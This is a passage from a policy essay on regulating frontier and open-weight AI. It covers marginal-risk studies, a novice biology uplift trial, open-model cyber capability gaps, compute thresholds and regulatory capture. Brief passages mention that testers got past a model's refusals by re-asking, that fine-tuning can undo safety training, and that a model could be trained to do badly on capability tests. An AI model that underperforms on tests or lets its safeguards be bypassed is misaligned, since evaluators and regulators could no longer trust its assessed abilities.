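### What the studies lacked in 2024

Kapoor and colleagues chose one study for each of seven kinds of misuse and found that six were incomplete. Besides Hazell's, these were:

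- Seger and colleagues on cyberattacks, who identified no particular attackers and did not compare open models with information on the internet or with closed models whose safeguards users had bypassed.
- Musser on disinformation, who showed that models make propaganda cheaper to write, but not that it persuades anyone. Distributing propaganda probably costs much more than writing it.
- Gopal and colleagues on biological weapons, who did not compare a model's help with what is already online and left out existing controls on buying the materials.
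- Ovadya and Whittlestone on voice-cloning scams, who covered every step at least partly but said little about how well the defences worked.
- Lakatos on sexual images made without the subject's consent, who linked the growth of "undressing" services to open models but did not compare those models with Photoshop or with closed models.

The complete study, by Thiel and colleagues, examined child sexual abuse material. As a baseline, they found that less than 1 percent of such material on the forums they examined was photorealistic and computer-generated. They traced most of the computer-generated images to Stable Diffusion, a family of open image models, and explained why watermarks and monitoring would not stop people from misusing these models.

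Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that an incomplete study can still reach the right conclusion. They assessed two cases themselves and judged the added risk from open models to be low for finding software flaws automatically, but considerable for making sexual images without consent. People had already used open models to make such images of specific individuals, and anyone could bypass the safeguards.

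The best evidence of added harm concerned image models, many of them small enough to run on a phone and far below the threshold in any frontier law. The evidence was thin for biological weapons and cyberattacks, the dangers that frontier laws mainly address. This supported the critics of SB 1047, but their position depended on its assumptions holding. The low estimate for software flaws assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that improving models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders.

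### A laboratory trial with novices

In 2024, biology lacked a comparison between people with an AI model and similar people with only the internet. Earlier studies had mostly tested whether a model helped people plan or find information, rather than work with living cells. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little or no laboratory experience work in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

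Researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone worked alone, without written procedures, on tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a laboratory virus. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

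Four people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five people without it (6.6 percent). The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8 percent succeeding compared with 55.3 percent of the group without AI, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

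So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The results are therefore compatible with no help or substantial help, but they make a tenfold increase on such tasks very unlikely.

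The trial also left out steps that would make a real attack harder, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. But it tested only novices, and a trained biologist might get more from a model because they would notice its mistakes.

The trial used only closed models, but with the companies' safety classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests, turned off. Users of open models can remove safeguards, so if a closed model without classifiers adds little to what a novice can do with the internet, an open model of the same ability should add little too. But the participants used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 added for about the last two weeks, and all of these are now more than a year old. The trial is fairly reassuring about novices using models of that generation, but it is much weaker evidence about the open models of late 2026.

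### The gap between open and closed models

The danger an open model adds also depends on how far it lags behind the closed models people can already use. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this lag for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. It found that the leading open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

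AISI gave the models 70 short tasks and several simulated networks to attack. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.AI, matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The open models were also cheaper. One long attempt at the corporate network cost about $85 with either Claude model and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

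A short delay can still mean a large difference in ability. Closed models improved sharply in April 2026, and the open models AISI tested had caught up only with closed models from before that jump. Soon afterwards, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a newer open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 steps of the attack on the same network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. But K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a well-protected company would be a harder target.

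Estimates of the gap in general ability are similar. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a report by an advocate of open models, cites the research group Epoch AI's average of about four months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the leading closed models and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

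Even with no gap between open and closed models, open models would still add some risk, because developers of closed models can watch for misuse and block accounts. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. Another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, sometimes refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got round this by asking again.

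### How Moonshot reduced a model's hacking ability

The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 is an unusually well-documented case of a developer reducing marginal risk before publishing weights. The model steadily got better at exploiting software flaws as training continued, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the increase to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed or fail. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

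It then tested the result on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had to get its own code to run on the target. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported these scores:

| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous open model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
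| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removals | 90.5% |

The removals doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5 to 19 percent of tasks, but it still solved about four in five. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls the reduction more modest than Moonshot's framing suggests. Moonshot argued that open weights should not extend the limits of AI hacking, and that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Moonshot also argued that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review.

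The scores come from Moonshot's own test, and results on other software may be quite different. K3 solved a third of the test's tasks, but it never gained full control when AISI and CAISI gave it 41 flaws in the code that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The best closed models gained full control with 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

How much danger K3.1 Pro added depends on which earlier model it is compared with. It solved more than twice as many tasks as Moonshot's previous open model, but fewer than DeepSeek's, which people could already use. Either comparison fits the definition of marginal risk, so an analyst could call the risk large or close to zero.

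### Small increases that add up

The main objection to marginal risk is that small increases compound when each new model is compared only with its most recent rival. Suppose each new open model raises the risk of a serious cyberattack by 5 percent over the level the previous one left. After *n* releases, the risk is 1.05ⁿ times what it was at the start. After 20 releases, it is about 2.65 times as high, even though nobody approved an increase larger than 5 percent.

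Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) argue in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that a developer should never justify an open release by comparing it with its own previous release. They warn that total risk could grow exponentially if developers did this.

Percentages can also hide how much harm is at stake. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) generally favours marginal risk for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, but recommends stating the increase in absolute terms. A 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. The paper also warns that if competing companies each include their rivals' expected models in the baseline, each can behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

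Developers have not agreed on a baseline for measuring marginal risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts their inconsistent use of marginal risk with the practice in most mature safety-critical industries, which judge risk against criteria set in advance. The problem could also arise in court if a judge treated any help an earlier open model could give as "publicly available", because each release would then narrow the range of harms for which the next developer could be held responsible.

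### Why a release cannot be undone

A developer that releases a model openly cannot repair or recall the copies other people hold if it later finds it underestimated a danger. It can ask websites to stop hosting the weights, but users can still pass them to each other directly. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers who had accepted a licence, but the weights quickly leaked to the public.

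The safeguards inside an open model are also fragile. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which a small number of harmful training examples undid a model's safety training. A skilled team needs to do this only once, because it can publish the altered version for people who lack the skill. The largest open models still need a lot of expensive hardware to run, which limits misuse.

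Removing dangerous material before training lasts longer than removing it afterwards, since a user cannot reactivate something the model never learned. Tse and colleagues report that models trained from the start on filtered data resist later tampering much better. Moonshot's removals may not last as well, because the company made them in the later training of a model built on K3. A user can also supply the missing information while the model is running.

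Small risks that accumulate across open releases are harder to correct because a release can't be undone. If a developer underestimates the danger of one model, that model stays in circulation and becomes part of the baseline for assessing the next one, which then looks safer than it otherwise would.

### What defenders of marginal risk can answer

A defender of marginal risk can reply that it is still the right measure for deciding about a single model. If people can already download an equally dangerous one, withholding the new model gives up its benefits and prevents very little harm. This is a good argument for a developer deciding about one release. But a law applies to a series of releases, so legislators should ask how much danger the whole series adds. Even then, the answer depends on how many of those releases their law can reach.

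The definition also doesn't require the latest model to be the baseline. Kapoor and colleagues allow comparisons with other situations, including hypothetical ones, so an analyst could always compare new models with the tools available in, say, 2023. That would stop the baseline from rising, but the analyst would have to estimate how much harm people would be doing today without any later AI, which gets harder every year.

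Defences can also improve, which is why Kapoor and colleagues included a step for them. If defences improve as fast as open models do, total risk need not rise. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed systems to find and repair weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. The gap is four to seven months, which is a short time to repair old software across a whole economy.

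Kapoor and colleagues did not present their six steps as a complete rule for deciding whether to release a model. The steps don't weigh benefits against risks or cover unforeseen dangers, and the paper sets aside the possibility of AI escaping human control. A finding of low marginal risk therefore doesn't cover loss of control, which several frontier laws and bills also address.

### Marginal risk in the 2026 open-weight framework

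In a framework published in November 2026, Tse and colleagues try to keep the useful part of marginal risk without relying on it alone. They are from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, which publishes the weights of its GLM models. The framework is voluntary, but it shows what at least one major open developer is prepared to endorse.

Tse and colleagues recommend comparing each model with existing tools and closed models before release to decide how much testing it needs. A model that exceeds the closed frontier should get the most intensive testing and an outside audit. One that matches the frontier should go through standard tests, and one well below it needs only simplified checks. They also want developers to test what a well-resourced attacker could get the model to do by training it further, since modified versions in use may be more dangerous than the one released.

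The decision to release depends on a separate judgement of total risk. If the risk from both the original and altered versions is broadly acceptable, the developer may publish the weights in full. If the risk is tolerable only with precautions, the developer should restrict access or release the model in stages. If the model crosses a "red line", such as a severe biological or cyber danger, the developer should suspend the release. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026, giving it first to vetted security partners and publishing the weights only after safety evaluations.

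These limits partly address the objection about small increases, because a model can cross a red line even if it is barely more dangerous than the last one. Tse and colleagues also tell developers to review periodically whether successive releases have added up to a larger risk. But they set no numerical limit on total risk, and leave the decision to an overall judgement about the model, its likely users and society's ability to cope.

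The rule still sets the amount of testing by comparing an open model with the best closed models. As closed models improve, a developer can publish increasingly capable models that remain "well below" the frontier and so receive only light checks. A model that would have needed an outside audit in 2025 might need only a simplified evaluation in 2027, even though it could do just as much damage.

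## Whether training compute is a sound way to choose which models to regulate

Most frontier AI laws cover models trained with more than a fixed amount of compute, whereas Tse and colleagues compare each model with the best of its day. A fixed threshold goes out of date as developers learn to build more capable models with the same compute. Some critics also doubt that regulators can learn much about a model's danger from its training compute.

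### How to estimate training compute

In a dense model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. For such a model, the rough rule of six operations per parameter per token gives

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Here are two examples:

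| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Compared with 10²⁵ (EU) | Compared with 10²⁶ (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 63% | 6.3% |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 360% | 36% |

The smaller model is under both thresholds. The larger one is well over the European threshold but would need almost three times as much compute to reach the American one. The larger model is about the size of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, which *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo et al., 2025) lists among the models above 10²⁵.

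A regulator can also estimate training compute from the hardware used. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, 10,000 of these chips would need about a year to reach 10²⁶ operations, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed. They estimate that the computing costs about $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for 10²⁶, at 2024 prices.

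### Hooker's case against compute thresholds

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, concluded that the two main thresholds governments had adopted by then were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Those thresholds were 10²⁶ operations in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked, and 10²⁵ in the EU AI Act.

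She starts from the claim that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changing. A model's abilities also depend on its architecture, its training methods and the quality of its data. A developer who removes duplicates and poor text from the data can reach the same ability with less compute. Compute also doesn't measure the effect of safety training, so a threshold treats two models with the same compute alike even if the developer has taught only one to refuse dangerous requests.

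Pistillo and colleagues, who defend thresholds, cite research that found better algorithms halve the training compute needed for a given ability about every nine months. At that rate, the compute needed falls tenfold in about two and a half years, a drop equal to the gap between the American and European thresholds.

Hooker argues that smaller models are overtaking larger ones. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, the best average score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 percent in two years. Llama 3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters.

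These comparisons are weaker than they look because they sort models by parameters, while the laws set thresholds by training operations. By the formula above, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens uses 7.2 × 10²³ operations, about as many as a 180-billion-parameter model trained on 0.67 trillion tokens. A small model may beat a large one only because it was trained on more text. A new small model beating an old large one also doesn't show that small models can match the best large models of the same year.

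The next premise is that much of a model's ability now comes from compute that the training count leaves out. One example is inference-time compute, the computing a model uses to answer a question. A 70-billion-parameter model needs roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations to write 1,000 tokens. If the user lets it reason for 100,000 tokens first, or has it write 100 answers and picks the best, it uses about 100 times as many operations and often does better, but its training compute is still 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

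Heim and Koessler disagree with Hooker about thresholds, but both sides cite similar estimates that improvements made after the main training run can raise a model's performance as much as 5 to 20 times the training compute would. With a 20-fold gain, the 70-billion-parameter model would perform like one trained with 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations. That is above the American threshold, although its main training run would still have used fewer operations than the European threshold.

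Distillation can also produce a capable model with a low compute count. A developer has a large "teacher" model write answers and explanations, then trains a smaller "student" model on them. The student gains some of the teacher's ability without repeating the teacher's training. If a law counts only the student's own training, a developer could spend 10²⁶ operations on a teacher and release a student with a count one hundredth as large. The EU AI Act partly addresses this by including the compute used to generate synthetic training data, but that is much less than the compute used to train the teacher.

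Hooker's last main premise is that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. Scaling laws, the formulas that relate compute to performance, predict a model's average error on text much better than its specific skills, and they are often based on fewer than 100 models. Programming ability has improved fairly predictably with compute, but other skills have not. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of early versions of GPT-3, whose arithmetic ability was close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations and then jumped.

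Biden's order also set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The model xTrimoPGLM exceeded it by a factor of six, yet Hooker saw no sign that such models were clearly more dangerous than earlier ones. A developer could also have avoided it by keeping biological sequences to less than half of the training data.

The same unpredictability can also support regulation, and Anderljung and colleagues gave it as a reason to examine models before release. But Hooker's evidence does rule out the idea that danger begins at 10²⁶ operations.

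Fei-Fei Li made the complaint more briefly in her *Fortune* essay, calling SB 1047's threshold arbitrary. The exact number was arbitrary, and Hooker found no policy that explained its choice of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over a higher or lower number. Most people accept speed limits, which are also somewhat arbitrary, but Hooker responds that fixed limits work for things that change slowly, such as how alcohol affects drivers, while the relationship between compute and performance changes every year. Any threshold will therefore soon be out of date, which is a more serious problem than its arbitrariness.

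### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler concede much of this. More compute tends to mean lower error, lower error tends to mean greater ability, and greater ability tends to mean more risk. None of these links is perfect, so they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They defend it because a regulator can use it early and cheaply:

- A developer can estimate the compute before training starts, in time to secure the model against theft.
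- A cloud company can check the figure from its own records without seeing the model's design or data.
- For a given training method, a developer can't cut compute much without making the model less capable.
- High compute is expensive, so a high threshold mostly spares universities and small companies.

They therefore want a threshold to work only as a first filter. A developer whose model exceeds it would notify the regulator and test the model, and the precautions needed would depend on the test results. Similarly, the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level before it carries out a full risk assessment.

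Pistillo and colleagues reach the same conclusion and explain why they would not start with capability tests. A test can show that a model has an ability but can hardly prove that it lacks one. Evaluators have no standard set of tests, and a developer could train a model to do badly on the relevant ones. The results also arrive after the developer has paid for the training. The 2024 Transformer article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that a law with no threshold would require expensive tests of every new model, including thousands that nobody expects to be dangerous.

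The two-stage approach answers the objection that many large models are harmless, because a developer can show that its model is harmless and then drop the precautions. The EU AI Act already lets a provider argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. The approach does much less about dangerous models below the threshold, since nobody is required to test them. A regulator could lower the threshold as a safety margin, but the rules would then cover more harmless models.

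Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the compute used in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, because later fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent. That advice is now outdated because developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning after pre-training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes this as the stage that teaches Anthropic's models to solve science problems and write code. Counting only pre-training compute therefore omits some of the training that makes these models capable.

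It is also unclear whether outsiders could check the compute figures. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 newsletter article, pointed out that a developer could split a training run among several data centres so that its full size wasn't visible from any one of them. Transformer thought it very unlikely that a company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it. Hyperdimensional wasn't very worried about the leading companies either, so the problem mainly concerns developers who set out to evade the law.

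### Alternatives to a fixed threshold

Hooker would replace the fixed compute threshold with one that changes each year. Regulators would rank each year's models on an index that combines compute with other measures, such as tests for biological or cyber dangers, and scrutinise the top 5 to 10 percent. The EU sets its poverty-risk line in a similar way, at 60 percent of median income, so the line rises as incomes rise.

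A moving threshold would go out of date more slowly than a fixed one, but regulators would have to collect test results from many more models to rank them. A developer also couldn't know before training whether the law would cover its model, because that would depend on what other developers released. The law would cover the top 10 percent of models even in a year when none were dangerous. Hooker sees this as an advantage, since regulators would gain practice and the models already in use would get some scrutiny.

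Other measures have similar trade-offs:

| Measure | Known before training? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Misses differences in data, methods and safeguards |
| Capability tests | No | Costly, and can't prove that an ability is missing |
| Effective compute, which adjusts for better algorithms | No | No agreed way to calculate it |
| Direct estimates of risk | No | Very little past data |
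| Number of users | No | Available only after release |
| Pre-training loss, the model's error in predicting text | Only as a forecast | Leaves out reinforcement learning |

Interest in pre-training loss is recent. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and go past each limit only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but warned that loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning stage. Loss therefore shares a weakness with a compute count that stops after pre-training.

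Some versions of SB 1047 also covered models with abilities similar to those of models above the threshold. Such a clause can cover an efficient small model, but a developer may not know whether its model qualifies until training is finished. Transformer described the clause as "a bit of a fudge" but possibly necessary.

### Thresholds for reporting and thresholds for liability

How much a badly placed threshold matters depends on what the law requires of developers whose models exceed it. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) defend thresholds for light duties such as registering a model with the government. They consider the unnecessary paperwork for developers of harmless models negligible compared with the benefit of knowing what companies are building. They want rules that restrict how developers may deploy a model to rest on a careful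 cost-benefit analysis and on criteria that regulators can change over time.

This deals with harmless models that a reporting threshold covers, but the threshold can also miss dangerous ones. The regulator then gets no report and may wrongly assume there is no danger, the false sense of security Newsom described in his veto message. Apart from that false confidence, the public is no worse off than it would be with no reporting law.

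A compute threshold is harder to defend when it determines liability. Suppose two companies each spend more than $100 million training a model, one with 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations and the other with 0.9 × 10²⁶. Both are equally careless, and criminals use the two models in identical attacks. Only the first company could have faced penalties under SB 1047, although the small difference in compute had nothing to do with its carelessness or the harm. A company planning a new model would also have had a reason to keep its training compute just below the threshold.

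Supporters of the bill could answer that the second company would still have faced ordinary negligence law. This reduces the unfairness, but the extra penalties would still have depended on an arbitrary number.

Heim and Koessler say that tort law, which covers compensation for harm, should not depend on compute thresholds. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that a judge deciding whether a developer could have foreseen a harm might treat high training compute as one piece of evidence among several. That would avoid a sudden change in liability at any particular amount of compute.

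### What the laws use in 2026

California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations and the EU sets its at 10²⁵, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining frontier model*. California's SB 53 also counts the compute a developer uses for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which answers part of Hooker's objection about compute outside the main training run. The law does not count the compute people use to run the model.

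These laws also use criteria other than compute. SB 53 reserves some duties for developers with high revenue, and the FRONTIER Act, if it passed, would also take spending on AI development into account. The European Commission can designate a model below the EU threshold if it finds the model's abilities or impact equivalent to those of models above the threshold, based on factors such as its training data and number of users.

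The state laws mostly require transparency from developers above their thresholds, so the defence by Casper and colleagues fits them fairly well. It fits the EU rules less well, because a provider above the EU threshold must also reduce the risks it finds.

### Evidence from efficient models

Hooker's prediction that capable models would fall below the threshold now has strong support. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year used less than 10²⁶ operations in training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the LessWrong forum, reports Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Anthropic's statement also covered some models that had advanced the frontier of capabilities.

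A model trained with under 10²⁶ operations is not a frontier model under SB 53, however capable it is, so its developer doesn't have to publish the report the law requires for each new frontier model. The law may still apply to Anthropic because of its largest models. A commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, could have used more than 10²⁶ operations. But a company whose best model stayed just below the threshold would have no duties under SB 53.

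The disclosure is stronger evidence against a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ than against compute as a measure. If the commenter is right, Anthropic's most capable models are still the ones with the most training compute, and a lower threshold would cover more of the others. There is also less evidence about distillation in particular. Hyperdimensional reported in 2024 that models with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4 on key benchmarks 18 months after its release, but neither that result nor Anthropic's totals show how much of the improvement came from distillation rather than better data or algorithms.

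Lowering the threshold would bring in more developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November to a proposed federal threshold of 10²⁵ operations, as EconoTimes reported in *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He argued that this was about one-hundredth of the compute used by leading models and could impose costs on smaller companies. Sacks and Anthropic could both be right if the largest models use about 10²⁷ operations while other very capable models use less than 10²⁶. Lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would then bring in important models that the higher threshold misses, along with some unimportant ones.

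For a law that only requires reports, the lower threshold seems the better choice, because an unnecessary report does much less harm than an unexamined frontier model. The choice becomes harder as the law imposes more duties on developers. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards, which would place a greater burden on a developer covered by mistake.

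## Whether the rules favour large companies, and how independent the critics are

A common objection to frontier safety rules is that they protect the largest developers from competition. Sacks's complaint that a lower threshold would burden smaller companies is one form of this objection. Many critics add that the largest developers want this protection. Political scientists call this regulatory capture, which *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes as regulated companies using their position to shape rules that benefit them or preserve their power.

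One part of the objection is that big companies can comply with a law more easily than small ones, so the law protects big companies even if nobody intends it. The other part is that big companies shape the law for their own benefit. Either claim can be true without the other. Legislators who distrust large companies can still pass a law that ruins small ones, and a company that writes its own rules may make them so weak that they burden nobody.

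### What compliance costs, and who pays

The claim that compliance costs favour large companies depends on those costs being largely fixed. A developer needs roughly the same lawyers, tests and paperwork whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. If compliance cost $5 million a year, it would take 5 percent of revenue at a company earning $100 million, but 0.01 percent at one earning $50 billion.

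In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences to build models or bans on open weights. They argue that these policies reduce competition, so more products come to depend on the same few models, and an attacker who finds a flaw in one model can exploit it in every product built on it. They compare this to the 2000s, when computer worms spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. They add that only researchers inside the few remaining companies would have the access that safety research needs.

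This is a good argument against the licences that Anderljung and colleagues considered in 2023. It is a weak argument against SB 53, which lets anyone build and release a model. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call greater transparency helpful whichever view of AI turns out to be right. SB 1047 falls in between. It required no licence, but if its liability rules had stopped companies from publishing weights, start-ups that build on open models would have had to buy access from a few closed developers.

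The market was also concentrated before any of these laws existed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53* (2025), attributes this to the high cost of developing AI systems. Brookings, a think tank, estimates that about five to eight companies fall under SB 53, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

SB 53 puts most of its burden on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A smaller developer only has to report basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. This short report costs almost nothing compared with the roughly $70 million of computing that such a model needs. A larger developer must also have a safety framework, regularly send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, and give employees a way to raise concerns anonymously.

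Established developers do have one small advantage. The law accepts a system card as the required report, and leading companies already publish these safety documents with new models. A newcomer would have to learn how to write one.

Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said in the announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that the bill covers only a "handful of companies" and not start-ups. This is mostly right, but a well-funded start-up could fall into the middle tier, since the revenue test is only $50 million over three years. It would then need the same yearly audit as a company with $4 billion in revenue. But it would also have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in those three years, so compliance would have to cost more than $3.3 million a year to add 1 percent to its spending.

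In 2024 Daniel Jeffries, head of the start-up Kentaurus AI, worried that officials could move SB 1047's threshold up or down overnight. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let officials raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them. This would protect small developers, but it would also stop officials from extending the law to efficient models that fall below the compute threshold.

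The claim that the cost of regulation favours large companies is therefore weak against the reporting laws, and stronger against licensing or against liability that discourages open releases. A direct test would compare how many new companies start training frontier models before and after a law takes effect, but SB 53 has applied for less than a year, which is too short to tell.

Fixed costs also give companies a reason to prefer one national law to many state laws, since each new set of rules requires separate legal work. OpenAI (2025) made a related argument to Newsom before SB 53 passed, warning that a "patchwork of state rules" could slow innovation without improving safety. But a national law helps small companies only if it is no more burdensome than the state laws it replaces, and a weaker law can also help large companies.

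### Which companies supported the rules

Suspicion about the companies' motives grew in May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged Congress to regulate AI. Goldman (2024) reports in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* that some people feared regulation would serve a few developers such as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta. If those developers wanted regulation to keep out rivals, we would expect them to have supported SB 1047.

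Most did not. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for regulation, lists the positions companies had taken by November 2025 in *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025). The table adds what OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026.

| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Federal rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cautious support after helping to shape the final text | Supported | Opposed overriding state laws in 2025; circulated a bill in 2026 that would override some |
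| OpenAI | Opposed | No public position | Favoured overriding state laws in 2025; backed the FRONTIER Act's independent audits in 2026 |
| Google | Opposed | Opposed through the trade group TechNet | Favoured federal leadership in 2025 |
| Meta | Opposed | No public position | Favoured overriding state laws in 2025 |
| xAI | Its chief executive, Elon Musk, supported it | No public position | No public position by November 2025 |

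Anthropic initially had doubts about SB 1047. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June 2024 that the bill's regulation came too early, according to Goldman. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and Y Combinator, which invest in start-ups, opposed the bill.

The large companies' opposition is good evidence that they did not expect to benefit overall from SB 1047. It doesn't refute the cost claim, because a law can hurt a large company and hurt its small rivals more. The large company might still oppose the law if its own direct costs outweighed the benefit of weaker competition.

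Industry influence weakened SB 53. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators changed the bill to answer its opponents, who included several technology trade groups. Legislators dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed whistleblower protection for contractors, and raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million. The higher threshold helped smaller developers, but dropping the audits helped the largest ones most.

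If this was capture, it was the opposite of what the critics predicted, because the companies gained by having fewer duties themselves and their rivals faced no new barrier. It could also have been ordinary persuasion, since some of the opponents' complaints may have been right. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's point that a rule matching what one group wants does not prove capture.

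### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI's position became harder to interpret in 2026. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked California to add rules to SB 53. A month later, Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* and announced support for four California bills, two of which concerned independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026) reported that OpenAI also wanted to require developers to pass evaluations before releasing a model. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* said this support for the FRONTIER Act's audit requirement was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal mandate of this kind.

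The Next Web's *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (2026) reported that political committees backed by OpenAI's president and a16z were spending heavily to promote a national framework that would override state rules. OpenAI's support for audits is consistent with wanting strict rules, a single set of rules, or rules it can meet more easily than its rivals can. The details of the audits would matter more than the endorsement, particularly whether smaller companies have to buy them and whether an auditor would risk losing a large customer by giving it a bad result.

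Sacha Haworth leads the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies. Gizmodo quoted Haworth's objection that the earlier federal draft replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling". On this view, a national law would benefit large developers by preventing states from requiring more of them.

### Anthropic's leaked draft bill

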